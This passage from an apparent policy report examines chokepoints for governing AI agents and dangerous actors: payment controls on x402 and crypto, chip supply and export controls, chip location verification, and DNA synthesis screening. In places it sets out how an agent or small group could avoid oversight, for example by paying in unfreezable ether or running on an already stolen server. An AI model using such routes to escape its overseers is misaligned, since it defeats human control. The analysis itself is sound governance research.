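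Hodge found that USDC accounted for 99.6% of the value of these payments, so Circle, which issues the token, could block almost any of them if it knew the address. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that three facilitators handled 71% of the volume in May 2026, with Coinbase's own service handling 33%. Coinbase also controls Base, which carried more than half of the transactions. TFTC complains that payments that supposedly need nobody's permission therefore rely on two trusted companies, Circle and Coinbase.

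Newer evidence supports what Aramonte and colleagues argued in 2021. CoinGape's *XRP Ledger Sets Milestone* reports that Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Amazon's cloud division have joined the foundation that oversees x402. According to Dune's *Market Data Feeds*, another protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, lets an agent authorise a spending limit in advance and then make many small payments within it, and Visa wrote a version for cards. The established payment companies are therefore helping to build the alternative to cards.

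But concentration among facilitators gives only limited control, because x402 is an open protocol and a seller can use a smaller facilitator or submit payments itself. Circle's position is stronger, because every USDC transfer has to pass its check whichever facilitator submits it. However, Circle has less time to act than it used to. Chainalysis found that the median time between an x402 wallet receiving money and making its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes by the third quarter of 2026. An investigator who needs a day to identify an address and obtain an order would usually be too late to stop the first payment.

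Tokens that nobody can freeze play a tiny part in automated payments so far. By October 2026, agents and other software had made about 10.9 million x402 payments on the XRP Ledger, but these totaled only 6,610 XRP, which has no issuer that can freeze it, and 9,870 units of a dollar stablecoin. At $1.50 each, the XRP was worth about $9,900, bringing the total to less than $20,000. These figures exclude agents that send tokens directly without x402, because nothing on a blockchain distinguishes their payments from people's. An agent trying to avoid attention might well pay this way.

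### Renting a server in three ways

Suppose an agent wants to rent a server for a week at $20 an hour, or $3,360 in total. It could pay with a card, with USDC through x402, or with ether, Ethereum's own token, which has no issuer. At almost every step, the companies that could refuse the payment differ between these methods.

| Step | Card | USDC through x402 on Base | Ether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the means to pay | Issuing bank | Exchange that sells the USDC | Exchange that sells the ether |
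| Approving the payment | Issuing bank and card network, including any limit set for the agent | Facilitator | Nobody, if the agent holds its own key |
| Moving the money | Processor, acquiring bank and card network | Circle, and Coinbase as operator of Base | Validators, but only if nearly all refuse |
| Supplying the server | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| Turning the payment into dollars | Acquiring bank | Circle, or the provider's exchange | Provider's exchange |

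If the agent pays by card, the issuing bank can prevent the rental by itself. The bank also knows who the cardholder is, and if the owner has set a $500 limit, the network can decline the charge when the agent exceeds it.

A USDC payment doesn't go through banks, but Circle can prevent the transfer if it has already blocked the agent's address. Coinbase can refuse to process a payment when it acts as the facilitator, and it can delay a payment on Base. Base's design includes a slower route through Ethereum, so Coinbase doesn't fully control the network.

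Once the agent has ether, only the cloud provider can reliably refuse the payment. The exchange that sold the ether may have records of the buyer, but it can't control how the buyer uses it. An agent that earned its ether from other users might not have needed an exchange. If the provider wants dollars to pay for electricity and staff, its own exchange could question where the ether came from, but usually only after the agent had used the server.

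An ordinary firm will probably choose a card or a stablecoin because it wants spending limits, receipts and the ability to dispute a charge. Payment controls work well for such a firm's agents and are getting better. A small group can do without these features, and if it already has ether, payment companies cannot stop it from spending it, though it still has to find a provider that will accept ether from a stranger. A state can use exchanges abroad. FinCEN says that MEXC processed more than $1 billion in direct transactions with Iranian exchanges and about $22 million linked to Iran's central bank and Revolutionary Guard.

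So only the cloud provider can refuse the agent in all three cases, and the less the payment reveals about the buyer, the more the provider has to find out for itself. If the provider requires proof of identity for every rental, the choice of token matters much less. If it accepts any payment that clears, it relies on checks by banks and networks that an ether payment never goes through.

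## Chip supply, open designs and rival manufacture

A cloud provider can refuse to rent a server to an agent, and a handful of companies can cut off the provider's supply of chips. One of them, ASML in the Netherlands, is the only maker of a machine that factories need to produce every leading AI chip. These companies can limit who gets computing power and how much, but they are too far removed from what agents do to judge individual actions.

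### From a design to a finished chip

Designing an AI chip takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. Nvidia is the largest designer, but estimates of its share vary with what is counted. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025) give it over 90% of the market for specialised chips such as GPUs in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, a summary of their paper for the Bank for International Settlements. The OECD cites an estimate of over 80% for GPUs used in AI. Epoch AI counts the computing power of all AI chips, including those Google and Amazon design for themselves, and puts Nvidia's share at over 60%.

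Google is catching up with Nvidia. Epoch AI reported in November that Google's partner Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. A buyer whom Nvidia refused could therefore ask Google or Amazon instead, but both depend on many of the same suppliers as Nvidia for the later steps of production.

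The next step is lithography, in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Finer patterns need light with a shorter wavelength. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light, at 193 nanometres, and the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometres. Nikon and Canon sell the older kind, but only ASML has managed to sell EUV machines.

Fabrication is the whole process of building circuits on the wafer layer by layer, with lithography repeated throughout. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates about 90% of the most advanced chips. According to the OECD, TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI chips used the company's technology. Samsung can also make advanced chips, and Intel has reportedly started large-scale production after investing $32 billion.

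The finished processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is memory chips stacked to deliver data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. In the last step, packaging, a factory mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) names TSMC as the packager for the leading American designs.

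| Step | Suppliers for leading AI chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and a few others | Nvidia: over 60% of all AI computing power, 80% to over 90% of AI GPUs |
| Design software and ready-made circuit blocks | Mainly Cadence, Synopsys and Arm | Together: over 60% of the software, 70% of the blocks |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, Samsung and Intel | TSMC: about 90% |
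| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | SK Hynix: over 50% |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | No published figure |

If a dozen companies design chips and all of them use TSMC, there is only one independent route. Samsung and Intel raise the number of routes at the fabrication step to three, but all three manufacturers buy their EUV machines from ASML, so the minimum cut for a new factory that uses EUV is still one. A refusal by ASML would take effect slowly, because a factory that already has its machines can keep making chips for years as long as it can get parts and repairs.

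Shortages give the suppliers another reason not to fear losing a customer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production, with the rest going to phones and computers. The three memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. A memory maker that turns away a suspicious buyer this year can sell the same memory to someone else, though it would have more to lose by doing so in a glut.

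### What a free design leaves out

Open hardware removes the need for some of the suppliers at the top of that table. A processor's instruction set is the list of basic commands it understands, such as "add these two numbers". Companies need a licence from Arm to use its instruction set, and Arm could refuse one by its own choice or on a government's orders. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began RISC-V in 2010 as an instruction set that anyone may use without asking permission. The association that maintains it moved to Switzerland in 2020, partly to reassure members who worried about American trade restrictions.

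An instruction set defines the commands a chip accepts, but someone still has to design the circuits that carry them out. Some of those designs are open too. The Chinese Academy of Sciences publishes the design of a fast RISC-V processor called XiangShan, and Nvidia published the design of a small AI accelerator in 2017. A company that starts from these can save much of the design cost, though it would still need to do a lot of work to produce anything like a modern GPU. It would also need software. Gambacorta and Shreeti attribute much of Nvidia's strength to CUDA, the programming system that comes with its chips and that most AI developers already use.

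Getting an advanced chip manufactured is a bigger obstacle than getting a design. Someone whom TSMC, Samsung and Intel all refuse to serve can do little with a design, whether it was free or cost $500 million.

Factories that use older processes are much easier to find. In 2020 Google and the American manufacturer SkyWater published the full set of design rules, which factories usually keep confidential, for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. Students and hobbyists have since had their own chips made. But that process dates from around 2001. An Intel Pentium 4 of that generation had about 0.4 million transistors per square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million in the same area.

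More recent processes are a better test of what a rival could do without the newest machines. Many companies, including several in China, can make chips at 28 nanometres. Google's first AI chip, in service from 2015, used such a process and could do 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Matching the peak speed of one H100 would take about 22 of them. Memory is the harder problem, because each of those chips could read only 34 gigabytes a second, about a hundredth of the H100's 3,350, and running a large language model depends heavily on that speed. A designer today could attach faster memory to a 28-nanometre chip, but the best memory comes from the same three companies.

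At 7 nanometres, the penalty for using an older process is tolerable. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, uses a 7-nanometre process that needs no EUV machine. By Epoch AI's sales data, just over three A100s equal one H100. They would cost about $38,000 instead of $25,000 and draw about 1,270 watts instead of 700. A government that wanted the computing power badly enough would accept that, so older processes give a state a workable way around the need for EUV machines if it can make enough chips.

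A small group could use an open chip design without having it manufactured by loading it onto a field-programmable gate array, a chip that its owner can reconfigure after buying it. Loading the design could take an afternoon. The array would be slower and less efficient than a chip built for the purpose, and somebody still has to manufacture it. A gaming graphics card is a better purchase for anyone who just wants to run a model.

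The more important effect of open designs may be that they let makers leave features out. Some proposals for governing AI, including the one from Gomes, rely on features inside the chip that report or limit what it does. Anyone with an open design can produce a version without them. Controls would then have to apply at the factory, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) includes inspections to confirm that factories make only authorised designs. Such inspections would work at TSMC if Taiwan agreed to them, but not at a factory whose government wanted the unauthorised chip.

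### What Chinese factories can make

China is the only country building a rival supply chain at scale. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, makes most of the processors for the newest Ascend chips. The United States has tried to slow both companies by restricting sales of advanced chips, EUV machines and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory.

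Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei will therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, whose chips are about seven times as powerful on average. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the extremes of the estimate's uncertainty, Huawei would reach 6%.

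Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the peak speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT will cost about $20,000, against $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices the B300 does 3.4 times as many operations per dollar, but the two may deliver the same memory speed per dollar. That makes the Huawei chip more competitive for running models than for training them, provided its software is good enough. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it couldn't finish a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to using Nvidia chips.

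Chinese chips show signs of improvement. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes some that already run popular models and are starting to train them. Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting many of them, and it plans to ship systems with up to 8,192 chips in late 2026. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with these large systems, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell how well they perform.

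SMIC's difficulty is lithography. Without EUV machines, it has to print the finest layers in several passes with deep ultraviolet light, which is slower and ruins more chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as TSMC's best. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

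A Chinese EUV machine would change that. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished building a prototype early that year. It filled almost an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it hadn't made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips. A team that knows the machine can work, and roughly how, should be quicker. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Chinese machines probably won't be ready until after 2030.

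For now Huawei has a more pressing shortage, of memory. Of the 1.5 million chips it will make in 2026, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories:

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory of another type, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign memory from stockpiles, or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
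| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Stockpiling can delay the effect of a control. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before the restrictions began. Chinese firms built up more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects the supply to run out in 2026. The US rule was therefore in place by the end of 2024, but most of its effect on Huawei was delayed until 2026.

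If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI considers a deliberately implausible case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories can supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Even then, Huawei would produce about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output.

The United States could also close part of the gap by exporting chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce until at least 2028 or 2029. That fits Epoch AI's figures, since an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and three million of them would be more than three times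 Huawei's 2026 output. The article also claims that Huawei would make less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027, which is harder to accept. The claim is roughly true for chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, where Epoch AI finds a gap of nearly 200-fold in 2026. But if all of Huawei's chips count, a 26-fold increase would match what Nvidia makes this year.

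All of these comparisons measure Huawei against Nvidia, which suits a race between the two countries but is less useful for judging whether the chokepoint still holds. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on Ascend chips and has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. A training run on the scale of GPT-4 takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which 10,000 H100s could complete in 58 days if each managed 400 trillion useful operations a second. On paper, Horinger could do it in about a week. Weaker software might stretch that to several weeks, but the delay would hardly matter to a government that wanted the model.

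Chinese output will also be large in absolute terms well before it is large relative to Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the main vendors' total worldwide sales of AI chips by about the start of 2026 at just over 15 million. Foreign chip suppliers can therefore delay the Chinese state's large projects and make them more expensive, but they can no longer prevent a project of the size that produced GPT-4. Few other countries have anything comparable to SMIC, and a small group has no prospect of building it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists some of the other things a manufacturer needs, including special gases, light-sensitive coatings, and equipment for depositing and etching each layer.

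### New chips and chips already sold

A government that starts controlling chip sales today controls only new chips. How much the old ones matter depends partly on how fast the world's stock grows. If the stock doubles every d months, chips sold before the control make up this share of it after t months:

share = 2^(−t/d)

With a doubling time of ten months, the old chips' share falls to about 8% after three years.

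Epoch AI's estimates suggest that a doubling time of ten months is a little too long. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the amount of new computing capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The total stock need not grow at the same rate. An earlier estimate had the total growing 3.3-fold a year from 2022, doubling every seven months, and Epoch AI found that it tripled in 2025.

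If the stock tripled in 2025, new chips made up two-thirds of it at the end of that year. Setting that stock at 1 puts 2025 sales at 0.67. If annual sales then grow 2.5-fold each year, they come to about 1.7, 4.2 and 10.4 over the next three years, and the stock reaches roughly 17. Chips from the 2025 stock would be about 6% of that total. If growth slowed so that the stock took two years to double, they would be 35% after the same three years.

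| Doubling time of the stock | Old chips' share after three years |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3% |
| 9 months | 6% |
| 10 months | 8% |
| 24 months | 35% |

The old chips don't get slower as their share shrinks. If a control had begun at the start of 2026, about 15 million H100-equivalents would have been outside it. If 5% of them broke down each year, nearly 13 million would still be running in 2029. The GPT-4-scale training run above needs 10,000, fewer than one in a thousand of those chips.

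Old chips might even become more useful. Pilz and colleagues studied image-recognition algorithms, whose improvement halved the computing power needed every nine months. If language-model algorithms improve as fast, three years from now one old chip could do what 16 of them can do today.

The share matters most where the danger depends on being ahead of others. A developer that wants to train the world's most capable model, or run more agents than anyone else, can't do it for long with chips that make up 6% of the stock. The same is true of contests between attackers and defenders, such as the search for software flaws, if the defenders can buy new chips and the attackers can't. Controls on new sales work well in these cases, and they work faster when the industry is growing quickly.

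Absolute capacity matters when a fixed amount of computing power is enough to do the harm, as in Toner's smallpox example. Once a model exists that can help a novice do such harm, the danger doesn't depend on what share of the world's computing power the machine running it holds. Controls on new chips do little to reduce this danger, and a lone agent on one stolen server may never need a new chip.

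Barnett and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider a more drastic control, a worldwide halt to making new AI chips. They favour it partly because rival states could easily check whether advanced factories had stopped. The arithmetic above would no longer apply, because the old chips would remain the entire stock. Barnett and colleagues suggest a halt could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without any control of existing chips or algorithmic research. That seems optimistic. If algorithms kept halving the computing power required every nine months, ten years of progress would make the old stock about 10,000 times as effective. Their argument is much stronger if a halt comes early and research slows without new hardware to test ideas on.

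A government that missed the chance to regulate the sale of existing chips can still regulate their owners, and most of these chips sit in the data centres of large companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% comes to more than 4 million H100-equivalents. These figures cover data-centre chips, not the gaming cards people have at home.

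None of this changes much for an ordinary firm, which rents its computing power from someone who can already buy chips. A limit on new chips affects small groups the least, because they need few chips and can buy them second-hand.

### Finding out where a chip is

Sales controls also fail if chips end up somewhere other than where the buyer said they would go. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like a know-your-customer scheme to enforce its existing rules and learn how people evade them. A more technical proposal is to have chips prove their own location.

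The proof would rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the answer after 8 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,400 kilometres in total and the chip must be within 1,200 kilometres. That rules out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but the chip can look closer only if someone has copied the key.

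In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated the technological readiness of this kind of tracking "Low", their label for technology without a working prototype. They rated data centre inspections and the tracking of shipments through manufacturers and distributors "High", which means only that no technological obstacle would stop governments from doing these things if they chose to.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, partly by measuring delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software was to be available first on Blackwell chips, and customers could choose whether to install it. An optional tool helps honest data-centre owners notice a theft, but smugglers won't install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025, called for location verification on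 export-controlled chips before they leave the country.

A mandatory version would need a rule for chips that stop responding. If the seller only records them, the buyer can disconnect the chips and keep using them. If the chips shut down automatically, a broken cable could stop a hospital's servers, and some governments would hesitate to buy chips that a foreign company can turn off. A compromise would be to stop selling new chips to any buyer whose existing chips stop responding. That would give a large data-centre owner a strong reason to keep its chips connected, but it would have little effect on a group that already has all the chips it needs.

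## DNA synthesis vendors and benchtop synthesizers

A group that owns its chips can run any model it likes, but if the model outputs a DNA sequence, somebody still has to make the molecule. That is nearly always a company that sells synthetic DNA to order. The vendor knows more about the purchase than any bank or cloud provider does, because the order includes the sequence and the customer's name.

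### What a vendor can check

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), calls synthetic DNA the best place to intervene against engineered pathogens. Its authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA screening projects and so has a stake in that conclusion. They and their research partners spent several months assessing more than 200 alternatives, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets. Most of these reveal little about what a buyer intends, or matter for only a few pathogens. Almost every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen needs synthetic DNA, and the sequence shows whether the customer wants part of smallpox or the gene for a fluorescent protein. Long, accurate DNA is also hard to make, unlike bacterial growth medium, which hobbyists already mix themselves.

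Screening covers both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. A match doesn't prove that the buyer intends harm, because vaccine researchers have good reasons to order such sequences. The vendor also checks who the buyer is, using institutional affiliations, publications and sanctions lists. It then fills, delays or refuses the order.

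Free software can do the first check in seconds, so the second accounts for most of the cost. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so a manual check adds between 7% and 20% to the cost of a new customer's first order, and an AI-assisted check adds less than 2%.

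Screening is fallible, and independent tests have found that some vendors that claim to screen don't do it well enough.

### How many vendors there are and how many screen

IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. China has 33% of them, the United States 25% and the European Union 11%. Up to five times as many companies make short strands.

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider count, in which only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. The 700 include resellers and makers of synthesis machines, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the page that describes the underlying map, so that total isn't comparable with IFP's 200. The 69 may exclude vendors that screen without advertising it.

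The share looks much higher when measured by sales. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) reports that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who commit to screening, hold a majority of the world market. Most synthetic DNA therefore probably comes from companies that have promised to check orders, even though most companies show no public sign of doing so. This resembles the hypothetical Market A, where the large firms applied a gate and many small ones supplied the rest.

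IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It argues that partial coverage can work if buyers can't tell which vendors screen, and if vendors report suspicious orders as well as refusing them. IFP and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande modelled a buyer who may give up, get caught or try again after each refusal.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the buyer picks vendors at random, a share c of them screen, and screening catches a dangerous order 90% of the time. One order gets through with probability p = 1 − 0.9c. Suppose also that each refusal ends the whole attempt with probability r, because the police act or the buyer loses heart. The chance of eventual success is then p / (p + r(1 − p)). With r at one half, the results are:

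| Share of vendors that screen | One order gets through | Buyer eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

Raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% barely helps, while raising it from 80% to 100% more than halves the buyer's chances. In IFP's model, too, patchy screening has little benefit, and the gains come rapidly above 50% or 60%. But if refusals never ended an attempt, r would be zero and a patient buyer would succeed in every row, so reporting matters at least as much as refusal.

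IFP supports its case for uncertainty with the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2% of cars carried one. The comparison somewhat overstates how well DNA screening would work, because someone who needs a single DNA order risks being caught far fewer times than a habitual car thief. If 2% of cars have a transmitter, a thief who steals 50 of them has a 64% chance of taking at least one that does.

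The 80% goal also depends on China. If every gene-length vendor outside China screened, coverage would reach only 67%, so about two-fifths of Chinese vendors would also have to screen. BGI and Tsingke, two large Chinese vendors, already belong to the consortium and attest that they screen. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* proposes adding screening to the agenda for talks between the two governments, partly because it places very little burden on AI developers.

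### The law in late 2026

The US Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023. In April 2024 the Biden White House issued a Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (nucleic acids are DNA and RNA), which required researchers with federal money to buy only from vendors that screen, though vendors vouched for their own compliance. The rule still had some effect abroad, since at least one German vendor adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

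In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days (Executive Order 14292). They missed that deadline by 15 months. Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticised the order for leaving the old framework's status uncertain. Vendors still faced a federal standard, due on 13 October 2026, that would judge sequences by what they do as well as what they resemble. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the government hadn't issued guidance on applying the standard less than two weeks before that date.

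The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats.) Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must do the following:

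- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers by posing as an adversary, which should give better evidence than suppliers' own assurances. After a violation, a researcher's institution can immediately lose its funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

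The policy's main weakness is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, so vendors that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and cite an estimate from Casagrande that 75% of American life-science research has federal funding. If purchases were proportional to funding, the policy would directly cover 22% to 30% of world purchases. The true share is probably lower, since pharmaceutical companies are among the largest buyers. A vendor with both kinds of customer may screen them all to avoid running two systems, but it is not required to.

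The policy is also in tension with IFP's case for uncertainty about which vendors screen. Grantees need a way to find out which suppliers are certified, but IFP warns against public lists of vendors that screen. A law that bound every vendor would remove the conflict, because a list would no longer distinguish between vendors.

Two bills in Congress would go further than the policy. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, or S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would cover every vendor that sells to American customers and would require audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. It would also cover companies that make synthesis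 equipment, according to a BillTrack50 summary. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

Support for a screening mandate is unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) was signed by life scientists, technologists and former White House officials, including, according to IFP, the Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Large American vendors also want a mandate, since they now compete with firms that avoid the cost of screening. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a vendor executive who signed the letter argues for one national standard, saying that separate state laws, such as one proposed in California, would be hard to administer.

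| Jurisdiction | Measure | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy of November 2026 | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and through them their suppliers | Full force in October 2027 |
| United States | S. 3741 | All vendors that sell to American customers | Before Congress |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
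| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody | Voluntary |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Vendors | Stalled over its rules on genetic modification |
| China | No national rule | Nobody | Some large vendors screen voluntarily |

The European proposal has the strongest penalties, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Member states would audit vendors according to risk, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. The British guidance recommends much the same checks as the American guidance of 2023, but funding doesn't depend on following it. IFP reports that the government has since named mandatory screening a priority.

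### Uneven uptake between countries

Zakaria and colleagues sort countries into adopters, partial adopters and non-adopters. They count the United States, the European Union and New Zealand as adopters and Britain as a partial adopter. Including the European Union and New Zealand among the adopters is generous, because their measures are still proposals. Only the United States has a rule with penalties, and it applies only to grantees. Much of Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America has no rule. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers reported little or no screening by the vendors they used. Zakaria and colleagues attribute this mostly to missing policy, cost and confusion, and find little active opposition.

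They expect the gap to widen unless governments act. Vendors in countries with rules gain experience, staff and better tools, so the standard that newcomers must meet keeps rising. Vendors that don't screen can charge less and ship faster, which attracts customers. Countries also disagree about which sequences are dangerous, and a small vendor without a specialist may not know whose rules to follow.

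Zakaria and colleagues would start everywhere with a basic sequence check, a verified institutional email address and a named person who handles suspicious orders, then add harder requirements later. The simplified model supports putting broad adoption first. Perfect software at 10% of vendors would stop 10% of dangerous orders placed at random, while software that caught only 60% of such orders would stop 48% if 80% of vendors used it.

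### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesizers could let users make DNA themselves instead of ordering it from a vendor. Simple chemical machines have been on sale since the 1980s, but they make only short strands. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) describes newer machines as of December 2024. DNA Script's Syntax STX-200, about the size of a minifridge, cost $292,000 and made 96 strands at a time, each up to 120 bases long. Telesis sold a $418,700 machine that joined small fragments but didn't make them. Evonetix and Switchback Systems had announced machines for gene-length DNA without giving prices.

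For the same report, professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus estimated when it would become possible to synthesize longer DNA. Length is measured in base pairs, the matched units of a double strand.

| Forecast of December 2024 | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First machine for 5,000 base pairs | September 2028 | August 2027 to May 2030 |
| First machine for 10,000 base pairs | July 2030 | July 2028 to January 2033 |
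| Cheapest machine for 5,000 base pairs in 2030 | $190,000 | $112,000 to $298,000 |
| Machines for 1,000 base pairs sold worldwide | 92 | 17 to 297 |
| Machines for 5,000 base pairs sold worldwide | 54 | 11 to 172 |

Developments since then are consistent with slow progress. In June 2026, IFP's later report still called the number of installed machines small and said they were "on track" to make longer sequences. In November, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) called the devices that need securing "benchtop oligo synthesizers", which make short strands. None of this tests the forecast much, because the forecasters gave a 5,000-base-pair machine only a one-in-four chance of appearing before August 2027, so its absence in 2026 would be unsurprising.

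The sales forecast may matter more than the dates. At the median price, 54 machines would bring in about $10 million in total, and 172 machines, the upper end of the middle half of forecasts, would bring in about $33 million. Zakaria and colleagues cite an estimate of $5.95 billion for the DNA synthesis market in 2026 alone. The forecasters therefore expected long-strand machines to exist well before they took much business from vendors. A few dozen machines are also easy to track, although one ungated machine could be enough for a single dangerous job.

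Export controls already cover some of this equipment. The United States and the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, list synthesizers that can make DNA strands longer than 1,500 bases. The controls don't apply to domestic sales, and IFP doubts that members enforce them consistently.

### A permission for every sequence

A benchtop synthesizer in a private laboratory can still depend on a central screening service. The new American policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, and cryptographic signatures are one way to do this.

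By 2024, SecureDNA, a Swiss screening organisation, had put a system on benchtop synthesizers that lets them make only sequences approved by a screening service. When a laboratory requests a gene, the machine sends the sequence to the service, which checks it much as a vendor would. If the sequence passes, the service signs a digital certificate that permits that exact sequence. The machine verifies the signature with the service's public key before it starts work. If somebody changes one letter of the sequence, the signature no longer matches and the machine does not start. A laboratory with no internet connection can have the sequence screened elsewhere and bring the permission in on a hardware token.

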